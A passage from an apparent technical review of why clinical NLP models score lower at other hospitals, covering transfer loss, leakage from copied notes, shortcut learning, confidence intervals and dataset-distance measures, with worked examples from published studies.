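| University of Texas at San Antonio | 0.837 | 0.699 | 0.860 | 0.138 | −0.023 | 0.161 |
| Philips Research | 0.852 | 0.695 | 0.829 | 0.157 | 0.023 | 0.134 |
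| University of Florida | 0.893 | 0.736 | 0.785 | 0.157 | 0.108 | 0.049 |

In Florida's row, two-thirds of the fall appears to come from harder notes only because the reference, Florida's third system, was poor, with a recall of only 0.68. Two other teams scored about 0.88 on the same notes, so the notes were not the problem. A weak *g* always makes too much of the fall appear to come from the test set rather than the model, so the highest local score anyone has reached is a better benchmark than a team's own attempt.

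The errors Lybarger and colleagues found by reading the predictions are consistent with a real but smaller transfer loss. UW notes contain blank templates such as "Tobacco use: _", and systems trained on MIMIC reported tobacco use there. They also missed "nicotine" and "toxic habits", and failed to recognise the names of Seattle's homeless shelters. Performance on living situation fell most, by 14 to 17 points even on the random sections. A few hundred local examples can teach a model most of these things. Microsoft's own team concluded in *Extracting social determinants of health from clinical note text* that accuracy falls at institutions missing from the training data.

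Later work on the same kind of task supports the same conclusion. Keloth, Selek and Chen (2025), in *Social Determinants of Health Extraction From Clinical Notes Across Institutions*, fine-tuned a generative model to find 21 social factors. Its F1 was above 0.9 when the training and test notes came from the same corpus, but models did less well when moved to another corpus. If models trained on each corpus score that well on it, harder notes can't explain much of the drop.

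### A prompted model as a control

When there is no local reference model, an easier check is whether the score also falls for a model not fine-tuned on either dataset, as it did with the patients' online messages. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) report the scores needed for this comparison in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*. To detect wording that reflects well or badly on a patient, they began with 55 keywords such as "pleasant", "unwilling" and "noncompliant". They extracted a short passage around each occurrence, and clinicians labelled each passage stigmatising, privileging or neutral.

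The training passages came from obstetric and gynaecological notes at Mount Sinai in New York, and the external ones from MIMIC-IV discharge notes in Boston, which cover many specialties. The best model on the obstetric test set was GatorTron, which received each passage with the keyword repeated after it and filled in the blank in "This sentence is: ___". Its macro-F1 was 0.957 there and 0.660 on MIMIC-IV, a gap of 30 points.

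Llama-3.3-70B received an instruction and the keyword but no labelled obstetric passages, so over-reliance on obstetric labels can't explain why its macro-F1 also fell 18 points, from 0.778 to 0.599. Something about the MIMIC-IV passages made them harder for Llama, and probably for GatorTron too.

The control doesn't justify subtracting 18 from 30 and calling the remaining 12 points transfer loss. That split requires an estimate of what a model fine-tuned on MIMIC-IV could reach, and Llama's 0.599 isn't one. Passages that confuse a prompted generative model may not confuse a fine-tuned encoder to the same degree. The result also depends on the prompt. Without the keyword, Llama scored 0.34 on the obstetric passages and 0.35 on MIMIC-IV, so its score didn't fall, but it was doing little better than guessing and had little room to fall.

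The difficulty is partly due to how Landi and colleagues sampled the passages. They drew the 1,015 obstetric passages at random, so common keywords dominate. One keyword supplied 127 passages, while half of the keywords supplied five or fewer. The researchers took exactly five passages per keyword from MIMIC-IV, 275 in all. Thirteen keywords never occur in the obstetric set, so 65 of the MIMIC-IV passages, nearly a quarter, contain a keyword for which GatorTron had no labelled examples.

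Even within a single hospital, samples drawn in these two ways would probably give different scores. For the same reason, 0.660 doesn't estimate how well GatorTron would do on Boston notes with keywords at their natural frequencies. Landi and colleagues themselves attribute the fall mainly to words whose connotations change between specialties.

The models' ranking on the internal test did not predict their ranking on the external one. GatorTron did best on MIMIC-IV (0.677) with ordinary fine-tuning and no repeated keyword, but this version had scored lower than several others on the obstetric test. Two fine-tuned versions of GatorTron and a small fine-tuned Llama all scored between 0.946 and 0.949 on the obstetric test, but scored 0.677, 0.592 and 0.508 respectively on MIMIC-IV. A team choosing among these three by internal score would in effect have been choosing at random. If the team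 had chosen by MIMIC-IV score instead, that score would no longer have been an unbiased measure of the chosen model's performance.

### Points, percentages and the reverse direction

A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 is 10 points, or 11% of the internal score. If the metric is accuracy, the error rate also doubles. These three measures can't be compared with one another, but papers often write "%" for any of them.

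Landi and colleagues report a "44% drop" from the obstetric notes to MIMIC-IV. The fall from 0.957 to 0.660 is 31% of the internal score but 45% of the external score, so they may have divided by the wrong number. They also fine-tuned models on MIMIC-IV and tested them on the obstetric passages, reporting an 11% drop. GatorTron's score fell from 0.803 to 0.714, which is 11% of the internal score. The table shows both drops calculated the same way.

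| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Internal | External | Gap (points) | Gap as share of internal score | Gap as share of external score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric notes | MIMIC-IV | 0.957 | 0.660 | 29.7 | 31% | 45% |
| MIMIC-IV | Obstetric notes | 0.803 | 0.714 | 8.9 | 11% | 12% |

One fall appears four times as large as the other in the paper's figures, but it is about three times as large when both are computed the same way. Landi and colleagues conclude from the difference between the falls that training on many specialties makes a model generalise better, and that specialty matters more than institution.

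The split casts doubt on this. Each direction supplies the other's local reference model, so on MIMIC-IV the attainable score is 0.803 and on the obstetric notes it is 0.957:

- from obstetric notes to MIMIC-IV, 29.7 points = 15.4 (attainable score) + 14.3 (transfer loss)
- from MIMIC-IV to obstetric notes, 8.9 points = −15.4 (attainable score) + 24.3 (transfer loss)

The model trained on many specialties has the larger transfer loss, and a hospital like Mount Sinai would give up 24 points by using it. Its gap looks small only because its internal score was low and the external passages were easier, so the two gaps are not evidence for the paper's conclusion that variety helped. The larger loss doesn't prove that variety hurt, because the MIMIC-IV model had far fewer training passages (about 165 against 609, if the team divided both sets in the same proportions), and a larger set might have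 reduced its loss.

Med42-8B, a medical version of Llama, is an even clearer case. After fine-tuning on MIMIC-IV, it scored 0.56 on that dataset and 0.82 on the obstetric passages, a gap of −26 points. The same model fine-tuned on obstetric passages scored 0.92, so the transferred version still scored about 10 points lower, a loss that the gap alone doesn't show.

Averaging the gap over the two directions removes the problem, because the difference in attainable score is added in one direction and subtracted in the other. The mean gap therefore equals the mean transfer loss, and for GatorTron both are 19.3 points. Calderon and colleagues rely on this property when they average over all pairs of domains. However, averaging needs labelled training data at both sites and gives no information about either direction alone.

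### How precise is an external score?

All these calculations treat each score as exact. If a model labels a share *p* of *n* independent cases correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), and an approximate 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side. With an accuracy of 0.80:

- on 100 external cases, the standard error is 0.04 and the interval runs from 0.72 to 0.88
- on 400 external cases, the standard error is 0.02 and the interval runs from 0.76 to 0.84

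Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many cases. The internal score also has sampling error, and when the two test sets are separate, the squared standard error of the gap is the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors. If a model's accuracy is 0.90 on 400 internal cases and 0.80 on 100 external ones, the gap is 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 18 points. The same result could come from a model whose true accuracy is only about 2 points lower on external cases, or from one that would get more than a quarter of such cases wrong.

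Transfer loss can be measured more precisely than the gap if *f* and *g* label the same cases, because cases that both get right or both get wrong drop out of the comparison. Suppose *g* gets 88 of 100 cases right and *f* gets 80, with 10 cases that only *g* gets right and 2 that only *f* does. The interval for the 8-point loss runs from about 1 to 15. If the two models had labelled different sets of 100 cases, it would run from −2 to 18, which doesn't rule out zero loss. The n2c2/UW task lacked this advantage because it used two UW test sets.

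There is no simple formula for the confidence interval of an F1 score, so researchers usually estimate it with the bootstrap. They draw cases at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have a new set of the same size. They compute the score, repeat this a thousand times or more, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In the n2c2/UW task, Lybarger and colleagues resampled whole notes 10,000 times to compare teams. Even with 2,010 UW sections, they couldn't distinguish Microsoft's F1 of 0.774 from the runner-up's 0.768.

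When one label is rare, macro-F1 is less precise than you would expect from the number of cases. Only about 35 of the 275 MIMIC-IV passages are privileging, but that label counts for a third of GatorTron's score. Landi and colleagues report a score of 0.660, with an interval of 0.595 to 0.721. This is clearly a large fall from 0.957, but the interval is too wide to tell whether repeating the keyword helped or hurt on MIMIC-IV.

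The local reference score of 0.803 is the least certain number in the comparison. If the team divided the MIMIC-IV passages as it did the obstetric ones, the score is based on a fifth of them, or 55. Its interval runs from 0.65 to 0.91. If we treat 0.660 as exact, the transfer loss on MIMIC-IV could be anywhere from −1 to 25 points.

The choice of reference model also adds doubt. Landi and colleagues picked configurations by their scores on a separate development set. On MIMIC-IV's development set, the version of GatorTron with the repeated keyword did far better (0.938 against 0.753), but it scored only 0.719 on the test set. With that version as the reference, the transfer loss would be 6 points instead of 14.

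## Why can a held-out split make a model look better than it is?

A generalisation gap can arise because a model does badly at another hospital, or because its internal score was too high. Leakage can inflate the internal score. If training and test examples share information, such as copies of the same sentence, the model can score well by remembering what it saw in training. Part of the drop at the next hospital is then just the loss of that advantage. Shortcuts do more harm, because the model has learned a surface pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but may mislead it elsewhere. A random split exposes neither problem, since it puts the same sentences and patterns in both sets.

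Leakage also distorts estimates of how much of the gap comes from transfer loss and how much from a difference in attainable score. It raises the internal score, which makes the external notes look harder than they are unless leakage raises the local reference model's score equally.

### Copies on both sides of the split

*Memorization vs. Generalization* (Elangovan, He and Verspoor, 2021) measured how overlap between training and test data affects scores on AIMed, a collection of research abstracts in which annotators marked pairs of interacting proteins. A sentence that mentions several proteins yields one example for each pair, and these examples differ only in which two proteins are marked "PROTEIN1" and "PROTEIN2". Earlier studies had shuffled all the examples into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, so a test example usually had a nearly identical one in the training data.

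When Elangovan and colleagues instead kept all the examples from one abstract in the same part, BioBERT's F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.64, and two older neural networks lost 13 and 14 points. The corpus, annotation rules and models stayed the same, so the drop came entirely from how the researchers split the examples. A gap of this size between two hospitals would look like a serious failure to generalise.

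Hospital data carry the same risk if researchers split them by note instead of by patient, because a patient's notes repeat the same history, often word for word. *CARE* (2026), a study of medical summarisation, found that 19.9% of sentences nearly duplicated earlier text from the same admission, and 484 of 500 admissions contained at least one repeat. The task was to pick out the important sentences, and both copies had the same label in 93.6% of cases, so a model that had memorised one copy could usually label the other correctly.

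Copying in clinical notes has become more common. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, analysed 60,127 progress notes from one American intensive care unit. In the notes of resident doctors, who are still in specialist training, the copied share rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while the share the author typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. Of 173 notes the team read closely, 46% contained text from another author, so splitting the data by author would still leave some copied text in both the training and test sets.

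Splitting by patient keeps text copied within a record from appearing in both the training and test sets, but templates can still appear in both because doctors reuse them for many patients. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, wrote a program that removes both copied and templated text. It uses the record system's log of templates and copying, and also searches for long passages that recur. In the records of 1,000 Stanford patients, it removed 47.3% of all text. Patient instructions had the highest templated share (62%) and progress notes the highest copied share (37%). The program removed 12% of the text in MIMIC-III, but this isn't comparable with the Stanford figure because MIMIC-III has no such log.

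Cahoon and colleagues found that removing this text changed F1 by less than two points in either direction on the tasks they tried. This doesn't show that duplicates are harmless in a random split, because neither of their main set-ups could raise a model's score through earlier training on a test patient's notes. For extraction, they prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro without fine-tuning it, and for most of the predictions, they trained classifiers on one group of patients and tested them on another.

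Training sets written by language models can be even more repetitive. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, examined 2.51 billion tokens (words or parts of words) that a pipeline of models had produced from 167,034 patient histories. Only 10.9% was unique. Each history recurred about 43 times on average, in whole or in part, because the pipeline attached it to the questions and relations drawn from it. A random split of these items would put almost every history in both the training and test sets. Removing the duplicates before training made a clinical encoder better at recognising diseases on external benchmarks, with the number of training tokens held equal.

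Repeated question templates may have exaggerated one of the largest recorded falls between internal and external scores. Hasheminasab and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders on emrQA, an American question set in which many questions are built from the same templates. Elangovan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models scored significantly worse on emrQA when no template appeared in both the training and test sets. If Hasheminasab and colleagues split the questions at random, their internal ROUGE-L scores were probably too high, which would have exaggerated the falls of 35 to 64 points on Pakistani notes. Leakage can't explain the whole fall, though, because encoders fine-tuned on Pakistani notes did far better on the Pakistani test than those fine-tuned on American notes.

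### Names the model has already met

Even a split that keeps patients and documents apart leaves the same diseases and drugs on both sides. Kim and Kang (2021), in *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?*, measured how much this overlap helps a model. They sorted the test-set names in two corpora of research abstracts, NCBI-disease and BC5CDR, into three groups: familiar names, which also occur in the training set; new synonyms for familiar concepts; and names of new concepts. The table shows the share of each group's names that BioBERT found.

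| Test set | Familiar names as share of all | Recall, familiar names | Recall, new synonyms | Recall, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-disease | 65% | 95.5% | 80.9% | 84.1% |
| BC5CDR, diseases | 62% | 93.3% | 74.9% | 73.7% |
| BC5CDR, chemicals | 64% | 97.8% | 82.1% | 87.0% |

A list of the training names, used without any learning, found 89% to 97% of the familiar names and none of the others. Overall recall therefore depends largely on recognising familiar names, which is the easiest part of the task.

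Kim and Kang also tested BioBERT on the name "COVID-19", which was coined after the NCBI-disease and BC5CDR corpora had been annotated. The model found 45.7% of the name's occurrences after fine-tuning on NCBI-disease, but only 3.4% after fine-tuning on the diseases in BC5CDR, where the model's overall recall was 86%. They blame the name's form, which is unlike that of most disease names. They also read 100 of BioBERT's errors on unfamiliar names and traced 36 to word statistics in the training set. For example, "encephalopathy" had always been the first word of a disease name there, so the model failed to mark the whole of "acute encephalopathy".

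Kim and Kang don't estimate how much unfamiliar names could lower recall at another hospital, but these figures allow a rough estimate. On the BC5CDR diseases, BioBERT found about 74% of unfamiliar names. If only 30% of the names at the new site were familiar, instead of 62%, overall recall would fall from 86% to 80%, and if none were familiar, it would fall to 74%. New names could therefore explain many of the moderate gaps between hospitals, but they could hardly explain the 26 points that GatorTron lost in Pakistan unless the sentences around the names were unfamiliar too.

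Overlap between training and test sets in the wording around a name can affect a model's score more than overlap in the names themselves. On BC2GM, a corpus of gene names, Elangovan and colleagues found that 2,308 of the 6,331 test names also occur in the training set, but this overlap raised BERT's recall only from 84.5% to 87.8%. F1 was 0.75 on the quarter of test sentences least like the training text and 0.86 on the quarter most like it. Part of this difference may arise because common phrasings are easier. On a corpus for classifying abstracts, the pattern reversed, with accuracy falling from 89% to 77% as similarity rose.

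### Tuning to one benchmark

Researchers can carry information from the test set into a model, often without noticing. *An analysis of entity normalization evaluation biases in specialized domains* reports that 63.3% of the test examples in NCBI-disease, a dataset used for entity normalisation, also occur in the training data. Entity normalisation links a name to its entry in a standard vocabulary, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" receive the same code. The paper also cites work by Tutubalina and colleagues in which stricter test sets lowered scores by 15% on average.

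BioSyn, a leading method on the NCBI-disease corpus, first cleans the text with steps such as expanding abbreviations and correcting a list of known misspellings. This cleaning added 8.3 points of accuracy on NCBI-disease but only 2.5 on a corpus about bacterial habitats. Another method, C-Norm, gained 12.5 points when its list of possible disease concepts was cut from 9,664 to the 751 that occur in the annotated data, including the test set. A hospital couldn't shorten the list this way, because it would need to know in advance which diseases its notes mention.

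The paper's C-Norm example is less convincing than some of its others. The paper suggests that C-Norm may owe some of its success to word representations tuned on the bacterial corpus. But replacing them with standard ones lowered its score by 5.9 points on that corpus and 6.8 on NCBI-disease, so their benefit wasn't limited to the corpus used for tuning.

Picking the best of many models by their scores on one test set inflates the winner's score even if the split is clean. Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 0.80 and make their errors independently. On 400 test cases, each score has a standard error of 0.02, and the highest of the 20 will be about 0.84 on average. On 100 cases, it will be about 0.87. Real models tend to fail on the same cases, which weakens the effect, but a popular benchmark may attract far more than 20 attempts.

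Choosing the model that scores best on a dataset tends to inflate its score on that dataset, so researchers usually choose on a development set that is separate from the test set. This inflation may be why one version of GatorTron in Landi and colleagues' study did much better on the MIMIC-IV development set than on the test set.

### Answers that give themselves away

MedNLI is a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Romanov and Shivade created it from statements about patients' medical histories in MIMIC-III. For each statement, doctors wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the patient, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Given a statement and one of these sentences, the model's task is to classify the sentence as one of the three kinds, so random guessing is right a third of the time.

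In *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018), a simple classifier reached an F1 of 0.62 when it saw only the doctor's sentence and not the statement about the patient. Without that statement, a model shouldn't do better than guessing. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, got 0.63 with a similar test and worked out why. To write a false sentence, the doctors often described the patient as healthy, with phrases such as "normal heart rhythm" or "no history of falls". For a sentence that might be true, they tended to add a common condition or habit, such as obesity or smoking. For a true sentence, they often replaced a specific term with a general one, for example a drug's name with "antibiotics".

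Of the pairs in which the doctor's sentence denied the problem or described good health, 84% had the label "definitely false". The same small group of doctors wrote the training and test sentences, so their writing habits appear in both. Real notes contain no sentences written to order like these, so a model that relied on those habits could not use them there.

The test proves that a shortcut exists, but not that a model with access to both sentences uses it. Herlihy and Rudinger also built a "difficult" subset by discarding examples that other simple classifiers had labelled correctly, so their own classifier was almost certain to do worse on it. Its F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.40, barely above the 0.37 for always choosing the most common label. To find out whether a fine-tuned encoder has taken a shortcut, researchers need to examine its predictions more closely.

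### Did BioBERT take a shortcut?

In *Large-scale protein-protein post-translational modification extraction*, Elangovan, Li and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned ten copies of BioBERT to find pairs of proteins in which one chemically modifies the other, and averaged their predictions. The most common modification in their data was phosphorylation, the attachment of a phosphate group. They took their labels from IntAct, a database that lists such pairs along with the article that reports each one. They used any other two proteins named in the same abstract as a negative example.

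On the test set, the model predicted phosphorylation for 24 pairs, and 15 of these matched the database, a precision of 62.5%. The test set contained 44 true pairs, so recall was 34%. The team then ran the model on 18 million abstracts and kept only confident predictions on which the ten copies agreed. Experts checked 30 of the phosphorylation predictions and confirmed 6, or 20%. In 19 of the 24 errors, the abstract did not describe phosphorylation between the two proteins. Three errors came from misidentified protein names, and in the other two the abstract didn't mention phosphorylation at all.

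The abstracts that produced confident predictions closely resembled the training abstracts and contained many words such as "kinase", so unfamiliar text is an unlikely explanation. Elangovan and colleagues concluded that the model could recognise the right kind of abstract but had learned only shallow features of how the proteins were related.

In their 2023 paper on internal validity, Elangovan and colleagues tested this idea with surrogate models, simple models trained to imitate a complex one. Their main surrogate combined word counts with a small decision tree. The tree used surface patterns, such as how much of the text a protein's name takes up and the length of the shortest stretch of text containing both proteins and a word like "phosphorylates". It had no information about grammar. If a model this simple can reproduce BioBERT's answers, BioBERT may be relying on the same patterns.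 They measured agreement between the surrogate and BioBERT with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| What the surrogate had to reproduce | Kappa, phosphorylation | Kappa, ChemProt |
|---|---|---|
| True labels of the test set | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| BioBERT's predictions on the test set | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| BioBERT's confident predictions on new abstracts | 0.85 | 0.44 |

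For phosphorylation, the surrogate's predictions agreed more with BioBERT's than with the correct labels, and they agreed with BioBERT's most on new text. This was not the case for ChemProt, a corpus of relations between proteins and chemicals, and adding distance features to the word counts did not improve the surrogate. Elangovan and colleagues point out that the ChemProt model may still rely on superficial patterns, because a surrogate detects only a few dominant patterns that someone has thought to look for.

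The phosphorylation kappas are weaker evidence than they seem. The team chose the surface patterns after inspecting BioBERT's predictions, which makes a match more likely. The database labels are also noisy. A reviewer who checked 42 positive training examples could not tell in 19 of them whether the abstract described the relation, and no simple model can reproduce partly arbitrary labels. On the new abstracts, the team had removed BioBERT's less confident predictions, which are probably the hardest to imitate. Word counts alone reached a kappa of 0.77 there, so the distance patterns added only 0.08.

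### The same fall without a shortcut

Precision also depends on how rare the true pairs are. Neither paper makes the calculation that follows. The phosphorylation test set had 44 positive and 308 negative pairs, so 12.5% were positive. BioBERT found 15 of the 44 (34.1%) and wrongly flagged 9 of the 308 (2.9%). If both rates stay the same and a share π of new pairs is positive, then

precision = 0.341π / (0.341π + 0.029(1 − π))

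| Share of pairs that are positive | True positives per 10,000 pairs | False positives per 10,000 pairs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (test set) | 426 | 256 | 62.5% |
| 5% | 170 | 278 | 38% |
| 2.1% | 72 | 286 | 20% |
| 1% | 34 | 289 | 11% |

If about 2% of the new pairs were positive, precision would drop to the observed 20% even if the model classified pairs from new abstracts as well as those from the old ones. A share that low is plausible because the test pairs came from abstracts that curators had already linked to a protein modification, whereas the large-scale run paired up all the proteins named in any of 18 million abstracts.

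The team applied the confidence filter to the new abstracts but not to the predictions behind the 62.5%, so the two results are not directly comparable. Elangovan and colleagues list nine phosphorylation predictions from the test set that passed the filter. A manual check found all nine correct, including three that were errors according to the database labels. With the filter applied to both sets, precision fell from 9 out of 9 to 6 out of 30.

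This larger fall in precision could also be explained by positive pairs being rare in the new data. The filtered model produced no false positives on roughly 300 negative pairs, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, precision would be 20% if about 1.3% of new pairs were positive. If the true rate is lower, positive pairs would have to be even rarer to give the same precision.

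Labelling a random sample of all candidate pairs in new abstracts, including those the model rejected, would do much to settle the question. It would show how rare true pairs are and whether the unfiltered model still flags about 3% of negative pairs. If it does, and true pairs are rare enough, their rarity could explain the fall without any loss of skill. About 1,100 negative pairs would be enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point either way.

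A stable rate wouldn't rule out a shortcut, because a shortcut that works equally well in both places would cause the same share of errors in each. Researchers could test for one by editing the abstracts. They could move the two protein names further apart without changing the meaning, or leave them close together and make the sentence deny the relation. A model that relies on distance would tend to get both edits wrong. Elangovan and colleagues recommend edits that change the correct label, and would count an answer as correct only if the model also gets the edited version right.

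The existing data don't distinguish between the explanations. Precision rose to 16 out of 30 when the team kept only phosphorylation pairs that the model had found in at least two abstracts. This is consistent with rarity being the main problem, since a repeated finding is more likely to be true, but the rule would also remove chance matches to a surface pattern.

A newer system limits what a model can memorise by replacing the names of proteins and modifications with placeholders. *GenPTM* (Bhowmik, Ross and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.96 on 13 types of modification, eight of which were absent from training. However, the model has an easier task because it decides only whether a protein is modified, not which other protein modifies it. The study also used abstracts already selected for the topic, so these scores don't show how precise the system would be across all of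 PubMed.

### Equal inside, different outside

Whether a model learns a shortcut can depend on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good held-out scores. Some of these models use the shortcut and others don't, but their internal test scores don't reveal which. If the shortcut were simply the best way to predict the labels, all well-trained models should use it and fail in the same way on external data.

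To check this, the team pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times on MultiNLI, a general-language counterpart of MedNLI. The models differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as the starting parameters. All 100 scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. The team then used stress tests, in which familiar shortcuts fail. One, HANS, includes sentence pairs that share most of their words although neither follows from the other. Accuracy varied much more on most of these tests, and the standard score predicted it poorly. The rank correlation between standard and stress-test accuracy was 0.07 for HANS and at most 0.43 for any stress test.

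Elangovan and colleagues cite a starker result from McCoy and colleagues, who also fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but between 0% and 66% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a model that predicts acute kidney injury from structured health records. Such a model can use laboratory test results, which reflect the patient's physiology, or the time of day when staff ordered the tests, which reflects the hospital's routine and may differ elsewhere.

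In Landi and colleagues' study of clinical text, three models scored almost the same on obstetric notes but very differently on MIMIC-IV. The models differed in more than their random seeds, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. Still, when an external score comes from a single training run, resampling the test cases doesn't capture all of its uncertainty. Another run of the same code, with the same internal score, might lose noticeably more or less at the other hospital.

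## Does the difference between two sets of notes predict the fall?

Besides leakage and shortcuts, covariate shift could explain the gap, with the model doing worse on notes from other hospitals because doctors there write differently. If this causes most of the fall, a hospital could estimate how badly a model trained elsewhere will do by comparing its own notes with the training notes, which requires no labels.

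### Ways to measure the difference

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, counts the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. It ignores meaning, so changing "No seizures since May" to "two seizures since May" takes only two or three edits, while expanding "CAP" to "community-acquired pneumonia" takes at least 25.

Sentence embeddings are an attempt to compare meanings instead. An encoder converts each sentence into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and sentences with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors *u* and *v* is

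cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Cosine distance is 1 minus this. To compare two datasets, researchers usually pair every sentence in one with every sentence in the other and take the mean or median.

Cheaper methods count words. TF-IDF gives a word more weight if it is frequent in a document but rare across documents, and cosine similarity can then compare the weights of two corpora. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the word frequencies of two corpora, *P* and *Q*, with their average, *M*:

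JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂(P(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂(Q(w)/M(w))

It is 0 if both corpora use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common.

For entity recognition, researchers can also count familiar entities, as Kim and Kang did within NCBI-disease and BC5CDR. *We are not ready yet* also compared the two corpora with each other. The overlap in disease concepts was 70% and 60% between the training and test sets of the same corpus, but only 32% and 24% between the training set of one corpus and the test set of the other. The names themselves overlapped even less, so the earlier estimate of how much unfamiliar names could lower performance was not extreme in assuming that 30% of names were familiar.

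### SciBERT across three specialties

In *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance* (2020), Khambete, Su and colleagues kept the hospital constant and changed the specialty. They took 2,955 sentences from MIMIC-III that name a cancer, a heart disease or a lung disease, and two annotators labelled whether the patient had the disease ("yes", "no" or "maybe"). The team fine-tuned SciBERT, an encoder pretrained on scientific papers, on each of the seven possible combinations of specialties and tested every model on all seven.

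Models trained on a single specialty had a mean AUC (c-statistic) of 0.92 on internal test sets, 0.87 on mixed ones and 0.83 on external ones. Across the 49 results, AUC fell as the median cosine distance between training and test sentences rose. Distance explained 35% of the variance in AUC for "yes" and 30% for "no", but almost none for "maybe".

The team's supplement lists each result. The six transfers between single specialties fit the explanation less well than the others. The table gives the AUC for "yes", and the local reference is the model trained on the specialty being tested.

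| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Median cosine distance | AUC | Gap (points) | Transfer loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | Oncology | 0.253 | 0.73 | 14 | 25 |
| Oncology | Cardiology | 0.249 | 0.90 | 8 | −3 |
| Oncology | Pulmonology | 0.242 | 0.90 | 8 | 3 |
| Cardiology | Pulmonology | 0.242 | 0.89 | −2 | 4 |
| Pulmonology | Oncology | 0.241 | 0.74 | 19 | 24 |
| Pulmonology | Cardiology | 0.240 | 0.83 | 9 | 4 |

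The distances in the last four rows are nearly the same, but the gaps range from −2 to 19 points. In this table, the gap depends most on whether the test sentences are about cancer. Models trained on either of the other specialties lost about 25 points on those sentences, whereas the oncology model did slightly better on cardiology than the cardiology model did.

The cause may be the type of note rather than the specialty. Discharge summaries supplied 68% of the oncology sentences, including every one in the test set, but only 3% to 4% of the others. Khambete and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and also found that embeddings cluster more by type of note than by specialty. The 49 results are far from independent because they come from the same three pools of sentences, so the paper's p-values (below 0.0001 for "yes" and "no") overstate the evidence.

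The distance also partly measures how varied each set is. Cardiology training sentences were about as far from one another (0.240) as from the pulmonology test sentences (0.242).

Models often transfer better in one direction between two sets of notes than in the other, and a symmetric distance can't predict this because it is the same both ways. *Negation's Not Solved* (2014) reported such a difference for older systems that detect whether a note denies a finding. Training on i2b2 notes gave an F1 of 0.95 on the test set of NegEx, another negation corpus, while training on NegEx gave only 0.81 on i2b2. Some of that difference may come from how hard each test set is, which a distance between texts doesn't measure either.

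### CancerBERT at two institutions

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-institutional Evaluation on Breast Cancer Phenotyping NLP Algorithms*, measured how similar two institutions' notes were, both as whole corpora and in the entities they contained. Their encoder, CancerBERT, finds eight types of detail about breast cancer, such as tumour size and stage. Teams at the University of Minnesota and the Mayo Clinic annotated notes under the same guideline. The TF-IDF similarity of the two corpora was 0.54, but that of the entities averaged 0.91. Doctors at the two institutions wrote quite different notes but used much the same terms for the cancer.

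The Minnesota model reached a micro-F1 of 0.864 on Mayo notes, against 0.932 for a model developed at Mayo, a transfer loss of about 7 points. More similar entity types tended to lose less. Across the eight types, the correlation between similarity and the fall from the Minnesota score to the Mayo score was −0.71, but with so few types the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.94 to −0.01. For one of the two older models the team tested, the correlation was only −0.35.

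The relationship disappears when the Mayo model serves as the reference.

| Entity type | Similarity | F1 at Mayo, Minnesota model | F1 at Mayo, Mayo model | Transfer loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer stage | 0.997 | 0.829 | 0.950 | 12.1 |
| Hormone receptor type | 0.992 | 0.942 | 0.993 | 5.1 |
| Laterality | 0.983 | 0.903 | 0.962 | 5.9 |
| Hormone receptor status | 0.982 | 0.819 | 0.943 | 12.4 |
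| Histological type | 0.888 | 0.815 | 0.950 | 13.5 |
| Cancer grade | 0.881 | 0.846 | 0.863 | 1.7 |
| Tumour size | 0.808 | 0.745 | 0.862 | 11.7 |
| Tumour site | 0.740 | 0.709 | 0.661 | −4.8 |

The correlation between similarity and transfer loss is +0.49, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. It rests on tumour site, and without that type it is −0.09. Cancer stage has nearly identical terms at the two institutions, yet the Minnesota model lost 12 points on it. The surrounding wording may have differed, or the annotators may have applied the guideline differently. (The Mayo model isn't a perfect reference, since its developers also pretrained it on about five million Mayo documents.)

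Zhou and colleagues also measured each entity's familiarity with the entity coverage ratio. The ratio is 0 if an entity never occurs in the training set and 1 if it always has the same label there as in the test set. If "left breast" is labelled as a site in eight of its ten training occurrences and always as a site in the test set, its ratio is 0.8. On Minnesota's own test set, models did well on entities with a ratio above 0.67 and worse on the rest, where CancerBERT had its largest lead over the older models.

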